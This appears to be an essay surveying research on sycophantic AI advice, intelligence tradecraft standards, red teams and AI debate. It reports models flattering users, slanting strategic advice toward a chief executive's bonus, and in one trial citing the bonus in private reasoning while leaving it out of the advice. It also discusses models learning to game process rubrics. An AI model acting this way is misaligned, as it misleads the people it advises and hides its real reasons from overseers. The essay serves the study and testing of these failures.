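The user trial measured only how much people liked the answers, so it could not have caught the problem. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over concerns like the ones these testers raised, even when user metrics look good.

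### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone described a dispute and the community judged them to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

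In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version felt 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who got one that disapproved of their actions. Across all three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair".

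The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologized.

### Sycophantic advice can still be useful

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared sycophantic advice with no advice in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave each of 1,500 people ten tasks chosen at random from a set of 30, which included investing money, supporting public policies and playing strategic games. People said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or didn't, and then made a final choice.

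The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it moved people away from their leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with correct answers. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% had expected the gap to grow.

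The likely explanation is that even a biased list of arguments contains some the user hadn't considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, but participants still didn't become more extreme than people without a chatbot. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests users don't want unlimited flattery.

This is good evidence that sycophantic advice can be better than none. The evidence is weaker for a board that has already announced a merger, because the participants had no reputation tied to their initial view. An evaluator choosing between two AI advisers also needs to know which is better, and in this study the less sycophantic one was.

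### Strategic advice that suits the boss

In the clearest recent test on business strategy, *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut research, postpone a marketing campaign or buy equipment. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the company was on course to beat that target by $40,000, and in the rest it was on course to miss it by $30,000. Cutting research or postponing the campaign would close the gap but reduce later profits. Buying equipment would not affect operating income.

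The researchers changed two sentences in the models' instructions to say whom the AI reported to. All versions told it to be objective. This table shows how much larger the recommended cuts to research and marketing were when the company was about to miss the target:

| The AI reports to | Increase in recommended cuts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The chief executive | 8.1 |
| The board | 3.5 |
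| An outside auditor | 4.3 |

Some increase may be reasonable, since a company might worry about missing a target for other reasons. The extra increase for the chief executive is the sign of sycophancy. It was 3.8 points compared with the auditor alone, which could be chance (p = 0.065), and 4.2 points compared with the board and auditor together (p = 0.027). The equipment purchase, which couldn't affect the bonus, showed no such effect.

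A follow-up with four models makes the explanation more convincing. The AI always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. Missing the target raised the recommended cuts by 12.2 points when the chief executive would get the bonus and by 4.2 points when the other executive would.

In the main experiment, five of the eight models recommended significantly larger cuts when the chief executive's bonus was at risk. The results don't show how common the problem is in current systems, because So and Imas chose some of the models expecting them to respond this way, and the set included Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini, which are well behind today's best.

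In one trial, a model wrote in its reasoning that the bonus should not drive the decision. It then advised the chief executive to end the research program, giving other reasons and not mentioning the bonus. So and Imas caution that this doesn't show why the two texts differed. But someone who read only the recommendation could not tell that the bonus had come up.

### How to test for it

To check for sycophancy, an evaluator can ask the same question with the user's view hidden, stated and reversed. For a merger, the results might look like this:

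| Version of the question | Answers in favor of merging, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No view given | 55 |
| "I'm in favor of this merger" | 80 |
| "I'm against this merger" | 30 |

The user's opinion moves the advice by 50 answers out of 100, which is useful to know even if nobody can say whether the merger is a good idea. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 14. The wording of the prompt also matters. *SWAY* (2026) reports that, in experiments, models were more sycophantic when users made a statement than when they asked a question, and that use of the first person also increased sycophancy. An evaluator who only asks neutral questions will therefore underestimate the problem.

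An adviser that recommends every merger would pass this test, so the evaluator must also change the evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) states both requirements formally. Let C and C′ be two sets of evidence that support opposite answers to question Q, let P be pressure from the user, and let π be the probabilities of the AI's possible answers. The AI should satisfy

- π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | no pressure, C, Q), so pressure changes nothing
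- π(· | P, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P, C′, Q), so evidence changes something.

The first requirement is too strict when the user knows something relevant. In the merger example, an adviser who wants to be right and hears the boss's estimate directly should give it a weight of 1/2, because the boss is as well informed as the adviser. An evaluator can measure the weight by changing the number the user states. If raising it from 4 million to 8 million moves the AI's estimate from 5 million to 8 million, the weight is 3/4, which is too high unless the user knows more than the AI. So and Imas avoided this problem by changing who would receive a bonus, which gives the AI no information about whether the research is worth funding.

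Comparing only the final recommendations can also miss sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists other forms it can take, such as leaving out an uncomfortable risk or matching the user's level of certainty. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that asking models to reason step by step can reduce sycophancy but also hide it. On subjective questions, some models ignored trade-offs to build a coherent, one-sided case. An evaluator should therefore compare the risks listed in each version of the answer. If the AI mentions a possible antitrust case only to users who oppose the merger, it gives supporters too little information, even if everything it tells them is true.

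### Remedies and their weaknesses

The simplest remedy is to hide the evaluator's view. In the merger example, an adviser who can't tell what the boss thinks relies entirely on research, which helps the boss most. Hanson suggests that real bosses often make their opinions clear anyway because they want to show dominance, or because their own bosses judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

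An AI adviser can infer opinions that the decision-maker never states. In So and Imas's study, the models used a compensation document to infer what would suit the chief executive. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) tested AI agents on financial tasks and found that a user's implied preferences caused much more sycophancy than open contradiction did. Using another model to filter out such information helped somewhat. But a filter could also remove goals and facts that the adviser needs, and it can't hide beliefs that nearly all raters share, because the adviser learns those during training.

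Developers could also use graders with opposed priors. *Yes Men in Tournaments* (2007) suggests evaluating employees by committee, so that no single supervisor's opinion matters too much. This removes the reward for pleasing one person but creates a reward for compromise. If one grader values the merger at 2 million and another at 8 million, an adviser who knows this and wants to be close to both will say 5 million, even if the research supports 9 million. As with expert panels, graders who disagree about the merger can still share a mistake about the market.

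Another option is to wait for outcomes. Block (2001) argues in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* that yes-men are mainly a problem in government, because companies that rely on them lose money and tend to go bankrupt. Companies do get this financial feedback on routine decisions, but a firm may survive a bad merger, and its accounts won't show what the alternative would have earned.

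Even full feedback wouldn't guarantee honest advice. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies experts who want to look well informed to people who later learn the truth. These experts can credibly convey only part of what they know, such as the direction of a change but not its size.

Suppose the board that was 80% sure about entering a market consults an adviser who doesn't know whether they are an expert or a guesser. The adviser's research favors staying out, but given the board's prior, there is still a 57% chance that entering is right. The adviser will therefore probably look better by recommending entry, even if the board later finds out which option was right. If two independent advisers both do this, the board hears only support for entering. If both had reported their research, the board would have put the chance that staying out was right at 69%.

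*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) proves that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and honest reports in a setting like Prendergast's. In the merger example, the boss could ask for two numbers, one from the adviser's research and one for what the adviser thinks the boss believes. The boss would combine them with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and pay the adviser according to how close the result is to the boss's own estimate. The adviser gains nothing by changing either number, and the boss sees the research figure separately. But raising one number and lowering the other can leave the pay unchanged, so even a slight wish to please could distort the research figure.

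An evaluator could similarly ask an AI to state what the evidence suggests before it considers what the user wants. So and Imas found that some prompt changes reduced the favoritism toward the chief executive, but generic disclosures of the conflict of interest did not eliminate it.

### When agreement is a good sign

An adviser may agree with a boss because both are right, rather than to flatter. If each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. The adviser will agree with the boss on 68% of questions, compared with 50% for someone who guesses. Frequent agreement is therefore evidence that an adviser is competent. This holds only if the adviser doesn't know the boss's opinion, because an adviser who does can agree every time without knowing anything else.

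Agreeing can also be the right response to a knowledgeable boss. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, point out that an instruction contains information, so a sensible adviser may follow it even when their own evidence points the other way. They add that an adviser may instead defy the boss to appear talented if only the adviser knows how good their own information is.

Rewarding dissent would make that temptation stronger. An adviser who opposes everything the boss proposes is as uninformative as one who supports everything, and may be harder to recognize because disagreement looks brave. The economists Chen and Ishida show that concern for reputation can produce such contrarians, so an unpopular opinion isn't necessarily an honest one. Organizations that assign someone to argue against a plan at least make clear that the objections are part of the job. The three-version test can reveal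 a contrarian AI, because its support for the merger will fall when the user favors it and rise when the user opposes it.

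## Do standards for intelligence analysis lead to better judgments?

An evaluator can also grade how an adviser reached a conclusion, even without agreeing with it. US intelligence agencies have had written standards for this since 2007. Their experience is a useful guide to grading AI advice because the agencies often deal with one-off events and researchers have tested both the grading and the methods it encourages.

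### The nine standards

US agencies failed to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in October 2002 they wrongly reported that Iraq was continuing its programs to build weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded with a reform law in 2004. According to an NDU Press article (2025), the law addressed poor sharing of intelligence and poor "tradecraft", the profession's term for its working methods. The law required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for ensuring that reports are timely, objective, free of political influence and properly reasoned (Belfer Center, 2024). This requirement led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015).

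The directive sets nine tradecraft standards. Here is a short paragraph of advice that falls short of them:

> We should close the northern border crossing. The rebels are bringing in weapons through it for an offensive, and we have high confidence that closing it will probably stop them.

| Standard | Problem in the paragraph |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of the sources | There is no source for the weapons. A satellite image and a paid informant would deserve different weight. |
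| Express and explain uncertainty | "High confidence" describes the evidence, while "probably" describes the event. The directive forbids combining them in one sentence. |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Someone may have seen weapons, but the offensive is a guess about what they are for. |
| Analyze alternatives | The rebels might plan to sell the weapons, or to defend a town. |
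| Be relevant and address implications | The crossing may also carry the region's food. |
| Argue clearly and logically | Closing one crossing won't stop an offensive if the rebels have another route. |
| Explain changes from earlier analysis | Readers can't tell whether this is a new view. |
| Make accurate judgments | "Stop them" has no date, so nobody could check it later. |
| Use visuals where they help | A map would show the other crossings. |

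A better version might read:

> Two informants, one of them unreliable in the past, report weapons entering through the northern crossing. The rebels are likely to attack within 60 days. This forecast assumes the rebels will use the weapons themselves. If they start selling them, an attack is unlikely.

The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and "unlikely" as 20% to 45%. The need for such definitions became clear in 1951, when an official intelligence estimate called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, asked colleagues who had worked on the estimate what probability they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

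The better version no longer recommends closing the crossing, because US intelligence agencies don't make policy recommendations. The standard on alternatives covers competing explanations and possible futures, not competing policies. An analyst could therefore meet all nine standards without comparing a closure with any other policy. An evaluator who uses the standards to grade strategic advice needs to add a requirement to compare policies.

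### How many graders it takes

ODNI turned the standards into a detailed rubric, which did not appear to be public when van Gelder (2019) described it in *The ODNI Rating Scale*. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people use the rubric to grade the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The graders were humanities graduates who had marked essays before, and they first trained together for two hours. They left out the standard on earlier analysis because there was no earlier analysis of these problems.

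The researchers measured reliability as a number from 0 to 1, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than from the graders.

| Number of graders whose scores are averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

With one grader, nearly two thirds of the variation in scores does not come from differences between the reports. Marcoci and colleagues recommend using at least three graders. Dropping the standard on visuals raised the reliability of three graders' scores to 0.76, almost as much as adding three more graders. Professional graders might agree more often, but real intelligence reports are harder to judge.

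Graders can't tell whether a forecast is accurate when a report is new, so for the standard on accurate judgments they gave 0 for an unclear judgment, 1 for a "conditioned" one and 2 for an "unconditioned" one. "If we close the crossing, the attack will fail" would presumably count as conditioned and get 1 instead of 2, although advice depends on forecasts of this kind.

Several graders complained of "box-ticking". One felt the rubric "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the writer did it badly. Another noticed that a report could score very well without answering the question. Graders also had to give a lower mark to a writer who explained a probability wrongly than to one who didn't explain it at all.

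### Testing a recommended technique

Agencies also train analysts in structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods meant to reduce bias. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by Richards Heuer. In outline, the analyst should:

1. List every plausible hypothesis and all the relevant evidence.
2. Draw a grid and mark how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis.
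3. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
4. Add up only the evidence against each hypothesis, and favor the one with the least.
5. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few key items, and list future signs that would change it.

The fourth step can give strange results. A hypothesis with ten strong pieces of evidence for it and two against would rank below one with no evidence for it and one piece against.

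*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a test of the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom were randomly assigned to learn and use it. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as his language and whether he had a job. The researchers could calculate the right answer from this information.

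| | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how well evidence separates the hypotheses | 80% | 32% |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Took the size of the tribes into account | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% of the 16 who could be checked |
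| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

A grader with a checklist would probably have preferred the first group's work, because it did much better on the top three rows. But it was hardly more accurate, and guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The experiment was small, so the technique could have raised accuracy by as much as 29 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 24. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, so the result applies to the technique as analysts use it rather than as Heuer designed it.

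The low use of tribe sizes mattered because the 12 facts fit the Conda and Acanda tribes about equally well, but there were six times as many Conda. The man most likely belonged to the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%. The technique has no step for taking tribe sizes into account.

Afterward, the same analysts gave each tribe a probability. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with the technique and 154% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Analysts who used the technique were much better at rating which facts were useful, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate. Within that group, the analysts who rated the facts best gave probabilities about as inaccurate as the others did.

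Adjusting and averaging the analysts' probabilities after they had finished helped more. Across both groups, the original probabilities were off by 23 percentage points on average. Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 100%, then averaging all 50 analysts, reduced the error to 9 points. Part of that gain comes from averaging away extreme answers, since random numbers treated the same way would give each tribe about 25%, with an error of about 14 points.

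### Why agencies adopted untested methods

Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that structured techniques spread because influential professionals endorsed them, not because anyone had shown they worked. In 2010, members of an online discussion suggested testing Heuer's technique. He asked whether they couldn't "have confidence in making a common sense judgment" instead. RAND, a research organization, found that US agencies had made little effort to check whether the techniques improved analysis.

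Mandel and Tetlock draw on a 2018 critique by Chang and colleagues, who warned that techniques meant to reduce bias could make judgments vary more. In Heuer's grid, for example, analysts mark whether each piece of evidence is "consistent" with a hypothesis, but the term isn't defined. One analyst may ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, while another asks how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence. Nearly all rebels may own a phone even though few phone owners are rebels, so two careful analysts could fill in the same box differently.

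The other part of the critique is that training warns analysts about overconfidence but rarely about underconfidence. As a result, analysts may hedge even judgments they have good reason to be sure of. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* similarly warns that formal standards have increased the risk of over-correction.

### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports. If forecasts above 50% are counted as predictions that the event would happen, the analysts were right 94% of the time.

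The researchers also calculated the Brier score, which is the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The analysts scored 0.074, but would have scored 0.240 if they had given every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. By a related measure, their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in Tetlock's classic study.

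If the analysts' forecasts were easier than those of Tetlock's experts, the comparison overstates the analysts' skill. One forecast was a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months, which most people could have guessed. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were ambiguous, although the results were still good when they included them.

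The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder and more important questions. The correction that best fit their record turned a 75% forecast into 90%. A minister who would evacuate an embassy only if the chance of an attack was above 80% might therefore have left staff in danger if given the 75% forecast. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, confirmed that the forecasts were highly accurate but underconfident. They also found that forecasts lose much of their accuracy when readers interpret probability words for themselves, which is a good reason to give numbers.

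The Canadian record shows that intelligence analysts can forecast well. We can't tell from it whether standards made them accurate, because no comparable group worked without standards. Mandel and Irwin report that most intelligence organizations don't track their accuracy, so those organizations couldn't begin to investigate the question.

### What an AI can learn from the standards

Despite these problems, evaluators can grade an adviser's process immediately, without giving credit for a lucky guess. Luck matters a lot when there is only one outcome. If one adviser is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and their mistakes are independent, only the better adviser will be right in 28% of cases and only the worse one in 18%. In the other 54%, both will be right or both wrong.

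Researchers have only begun to grade AI-written intelligence this way. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found that studies of AI that gathers and analyzes public information largely lacked evaluation by human analysts. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) is a benchmark for AI-drafted reports on cyberattacks. Some of its tasks, such as extracting the technical traces of an attack from an article, have checkable answers. It grades the others by experts' criteria for a useful report.

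An AI trained on process grades may learn to imitate careful analysis without doing any. A model with no information about the border could have written the improved paragraph above, including the detail about the unreliable informant. A model gets marks for naming an alternative explanation, but no extra marks for finding out whether it is true unless the grader checks.

An AI can imitate the proper use of probability words just as easily. If 60% of the events in a set of forecasts happen, an AI could call every event "likely" and satisfy the directive's definition. With each forecast scored as 60%, its Brier score would be 0.240, but the forecasts would not distinguish the events that happen from those that don't.

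The written reasoning may also have little to do with the answer. More than a third of the analysts using Heuer's technique reached a conclusion that didn't match their own grid. AI advice can have the same problem. In So and Imas's trial, an executive's bonus appeared in a model's private reasoning but not in its advice. Grading the visible reasoning more strictly could improve the explanations without changing the answers.

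An evaluator can check whether an AI's estimate depends on its stated assumptions by presenting the signs that the AI listed as reasons to revise it. In the border example, the evaluator could tell the AI that the rebels have begun selling the weapons, then see whether it rates an attack as unlikely. If the estimate doesn't change, it didn't depend on the stated assumption. An AI could not pass this check by adding caveats that it ignores.

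Process grades can also reward agreement with the grader, who decides which alternatives are plausible enough to need discussion. In 2002, a grader who was sure that Iraq possessed banned weapons might not have marked down a report for ignoring the possibility that it had none. The standard on earlier analysis gives writers a smaller incentive to keep to the agency's previous view, because they then have less to explain.

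### Linking process grades to outcomes

Researchers have shown that some ways of working improve forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) found that, in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, less than an hour of training in probability and bias improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covered more than 150,000 forecasts of 199 events, found that such training predicted accuracy, as did working in teams that discussed their reasons. These studies support teaching people to reason better, but they don't show that a report with a higher process grade is more likely to be right.

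An agency could test whether the standards lead to better judgments by having at least three people grade each report against them before anyone knows the outcome, then scoring the report's forecasts as events unfold. It should compare forecasts of similar difficulty, since writers may find it easier to produce a tidy report on an easy question. It should also test each standard separately and drop those that don't predict accuracy.

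Such a study needs more reports when grading is inconsistent. Suppose process grades would have a correlation of 0.2 with accuracy if they were perfectly reliable. To have an 80% chance of detecting the link, the agency would need about 320 reports if three graders scored each one, and about 530 if one grader did.

Any link between meeting the standards and making better judgments in human work might not hold for AI. A person who describes a source's weaknesses has usually looked into the source, but a model can learn to write such a description without doing so. Developers could test this by training one copy of a model on grades for how well its analysis meets the standards, leaving another copy untrained, and comparing their forecasts of events after both models' training data end. If the trained copy got better grades but no better Brier score, the training would have taught it only to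 look careful. Developers would need to repeat the test after further training, because a model may first learn useful habits and only later learn to exploit the rubric.

Even this would leave out much of what matters for advice. Of the 3,881 judgments in the Canadian reports, Mandel and Barnes set aside the 15% of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". An evaluator could score those only if X happened.

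## Do red teams and devil's advocates improve strategic decisions?

Tradecraft standards require analysts to consider alternatives to their own conclusions, but an analyst can do this half-heartedly. Organizations that want a more serious challenge can assign someone else to make it.

### Three ways to organize disagreement

Suppose a firm plans to buy a rival. A red team attacks the plan, for example by playing a competitor who poaches the rival's best engineers. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the purchase, whatever they personally believe. In competitive analysis, two teams separately estimate the rival's worth from the same file.

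Showing that the purchase has flaws doesn't show that opening new shops would be better. Dialectical inquiry, a variant of devil's advocacy, is meant to address this problem. Cosier explains that it requires the critic to propose an alternative, which a devil's advocate need not do.

### How Team B came about

The best-known competitive analysis took place in 1976. US intelligence agencies wrote a yearly estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought the estimates understated the threat. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted the board's proposal for a competing analysis, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it. Three outside groups then received the agencies' data. One studied Soviet air defenses, another studied missile accuracy, and the third, usually called Team B, studied Soviet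 objectives.

Team B's report, published as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the team's members were "deliberately selected" from experts known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The historian Richard Pipes led the team. In *Team B* (1986), he recalls picking two members from the CIA's list and proposing nine others, of whom the agency accepted seven. When he asked officials whether the team should judge between competing views or advocate one, they told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the official estimate. Team B's instructions were therefore partly those of a devil's advocate, although it had the same evidence as its rivals.

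The team concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority in every branch of the military and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the official analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans.

The two sides met on November 5, 1976. The CIA sent young analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to face generals, senior officials and professors. Pipes recalls that one question left the CIA's main speaker unable to speak. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) criticized the mismatch. The outcome of a confrontation like this depends on rank and debating skill at least as much as on evidence.

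### What later evidence showed

Team B expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The actual number was 235, according to *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a retrospective by Raymond Garthoff published by the CIA. Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. Because Team B had attacked the CIA, a separate check from Soviet archives is useful.

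In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used Soviet documents to check estimates of missile accuracy. The figures below give the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads would land, so a smaller number means a more accurate missile.

| Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads | US estimate before Team B | Later US estimate | Soviet records |
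|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 470 m | about 400 m | 650 to 700 m |
| Improved versions | 280 m | 220 to 280 m | 350 to 430 m |

A constructive discussion can make an estimate worse. The Senate committee had found the technical discussions the most rewarding part of the exercise because both sides listened to each other. But the official estimates already overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The outside critics argued that the missiles were even more accurate, and the later estimates moved further from the truth.

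Team B also drew a strange conclusion from missing evidence. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to find submarines without using sound, but US intelligence had seen no working system. Team B suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that such a system exists, and a 60% chance that US intelligence would miss it if it did. Finding nothing should lower the analyst's estimate to

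(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 20%.

Finding no evidence of the system didn't rule it out, and Team B was right to object to official forecasts that gave the Soviets almost no chance of success over the next ten years. But the lack of evidence was still a reason to worry less.

### Why both sides claim vindication

In 1995 a Pentagon contractor completed a study based on interviews with former Soviet defense officials. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarizes the study, which contains findings that each side can cite.

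Team B's defenders can point out that the Soviet Union did seek superiority, especially in long-range missiles. Official estimates in the 1960s had also predicted far too few of those missiles, as Garthoff accepts. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025) reprints parts of the report with an introduction that still calls the earlier estimates "divorced from reality".

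Critics can point out that the former officials attributed the buildup to fear of an American first strike and to a defense industry that produced more weapons than the armed forces wanted. A 1968 Soviet study found that the country could not win a nuclear war even by striking first, and according to the interviews, nobody in the leadership believed that survival was possible. These officials may have wanted to make their own side look defensive, but their account fits the modest accuracy of the missiles.

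Team B was therefore partly right about what Soviet leaders wanted but mostly wrong about why they wanted it. The mistake about motives matters more for policy, because threatening a frightened opponent may be more dangerous than threatening a confident one. A defender of Team B could reply that the American buildup of the 1980s prevented the aggression it expected. Nobody can check this, because we can't observe what Soviet leaders would have done without the buildup.

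The two sides disagree even about what the Team B exercise changed. Pipes says the official team had accepted Team B's position on all essential points by December 1976. Garthoff says the exercise had little direct effect and that new evidence explains the later changes.

### When the choice of critics decides the answer

The Senate committee concluded that Team B's membership had predetermined its findings. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that skeptics were the right people to work out why earlier estimates had gone wrong. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the quality of the two analyses but refused to ask which was accurate.

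Moynihan's argument justifies asking skeptics for specific criticisms, but an evaluator still learns very little from their overall verdict. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the official estimate understates the threat.

| Panel | Chance it reports an understatement if there is one | Chance it reports one if there isn't | Evaluator's estimate after such a report |
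|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed views | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Chosen for somber views | 98% | 90% | 52% |

The second panel would have reached nearly the same verdict whatever the evidence, so its verdict should barely change the evaluator's mind. Its individual claims can still be useful, since a forecast of 500 bombers is worth checking no matter who makes it. The evaluator could also ask another panel with the opposite leaning for its own forecast.

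### What counted as a better decision in experiments

Psychologists and management researchers have tested devil's advocates in the laboratory for decades. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, note that much of this research used one type of task, predicting a number from a few clues. For example, participants estimated a company's price-to-earnings ratio from other financial figures, and researchers judged the decision by how close the estimate came to the right answer. In these experiments, Cosier and his colleagues found that dialectical inquiry did no better than devil's advocacy, and sometimes worse. Schweiger and Finger argue that features of the task could have biased these comparisons.

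Other studies gave groups a business case and had judges rate their recommendations. In one from 1986, Schweiger and two colleagues found that both methods led to higher-rated recommendations than seeking consensus. But the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their decisions more readily, so a firm that chose a method by surveying its managers would have picked the one that produced lower-rated recommendations.

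Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports that past research found devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry more beneficial than relying on an unchallenged expert.

This is reasonable evidence that organized criticism helps people use the information they have, but much weaker evidence that it improves strategic decisions. Predicting a financial ratio has a right answer, and the judges rated the business cases without seeing any company carry out the recommendations.

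### Sincere dissent and role-play

Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared how sincere dissenters and people playing devil's advocate affected a group's thinking. Sincere dissenters prompted the others to produce more ideas and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did, including those known to hold the view they were arguing. The study judged results by how original the thinking was and did not measure whether decisions turned out well.

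Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) suggests that organizations still prefer the devil's advocate role because they want the benefits of dissent without the conflict and dislike it causes between colleagues.

Sincere dissent also contains information that role-play lacks. If an experienced finance director opposes a merger, that opposition is some evidence against the merger, even before anyone hears the reasons. A devil's advocate would oppose any merger, so only the arguments they give can count as evidence.

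Real disagreement can have drawbacks too. De Dreu and Weingart mention an experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion. But their meta-analysis found that teams with more conflict over their work tended to perform worse. That doesn't prove that conflict caused the poor performance, since people also have more to argue about when a project is failing.

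### AI as devil's advocate

An AI critic costs little to run, doesn't tire, and has no career to risk by objecting. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues tested language models as devil's advocates in groups making decisions with help from another AI. They found some evidence that a critic that challenged the AI's recommendation, rather than the group's majority view, helped groups judge when to rely on the recommendation. They could measure this because the decisions had known answers.

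An AI told to attack a plan can write ten plausible criticisms of almost any plan, so its objections don't show that the plan is bad. A decision-maker may still give up a good plan because the list is long. An evaluator could test whether the AI can tell good plans from bad ones by giving it 20 plans with a serious planted flaw and 20 similar plans without it. If the AI reports the flaw in 18 of the first group and 17 of the second, it is repeating a standard objection. Its warnings deserve attention if it reports the flaw in 18 of the first group and only 2 of the second, at least for flaws of that kind.

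### How AI debate is supposed to work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a method of scalable oversight in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a less knowledgeable person judges which one won. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for mistakes.

Suppose two AI systems disagree about what a firm spent on 64 shops. One says 64 million, which is correct, and the other says 70 million. The judge has no time to read 64 invoices, so each round goes like this:

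1. The AI that claimed 70 million divides its total between two groups of 32 shops.
2. Since the total is wrong, the figure for at least one group must also be wrong. The honest AI points to that group.
3. The dishonest AI divides that figure between two groups of 16, and so on.

After six rounds, the argument has narrowed to a single shop, and the judge can tell who was lying by reading one invoice. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole budget, but the argument has to end in something the judge can check.

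A 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues fits this explanation. AI systems debated questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote passages, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

Results are less encouraging when judges have no such text to rely on. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 192 people hard questions with two possible answers and let them chat with GPT-3.5. Half the participants also read an AI-written argument for each answer, a very short form of debate.

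| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 75% |
| People who chatted with the AI | 69% |
| People who chatted with it and read both arguments | 73% |

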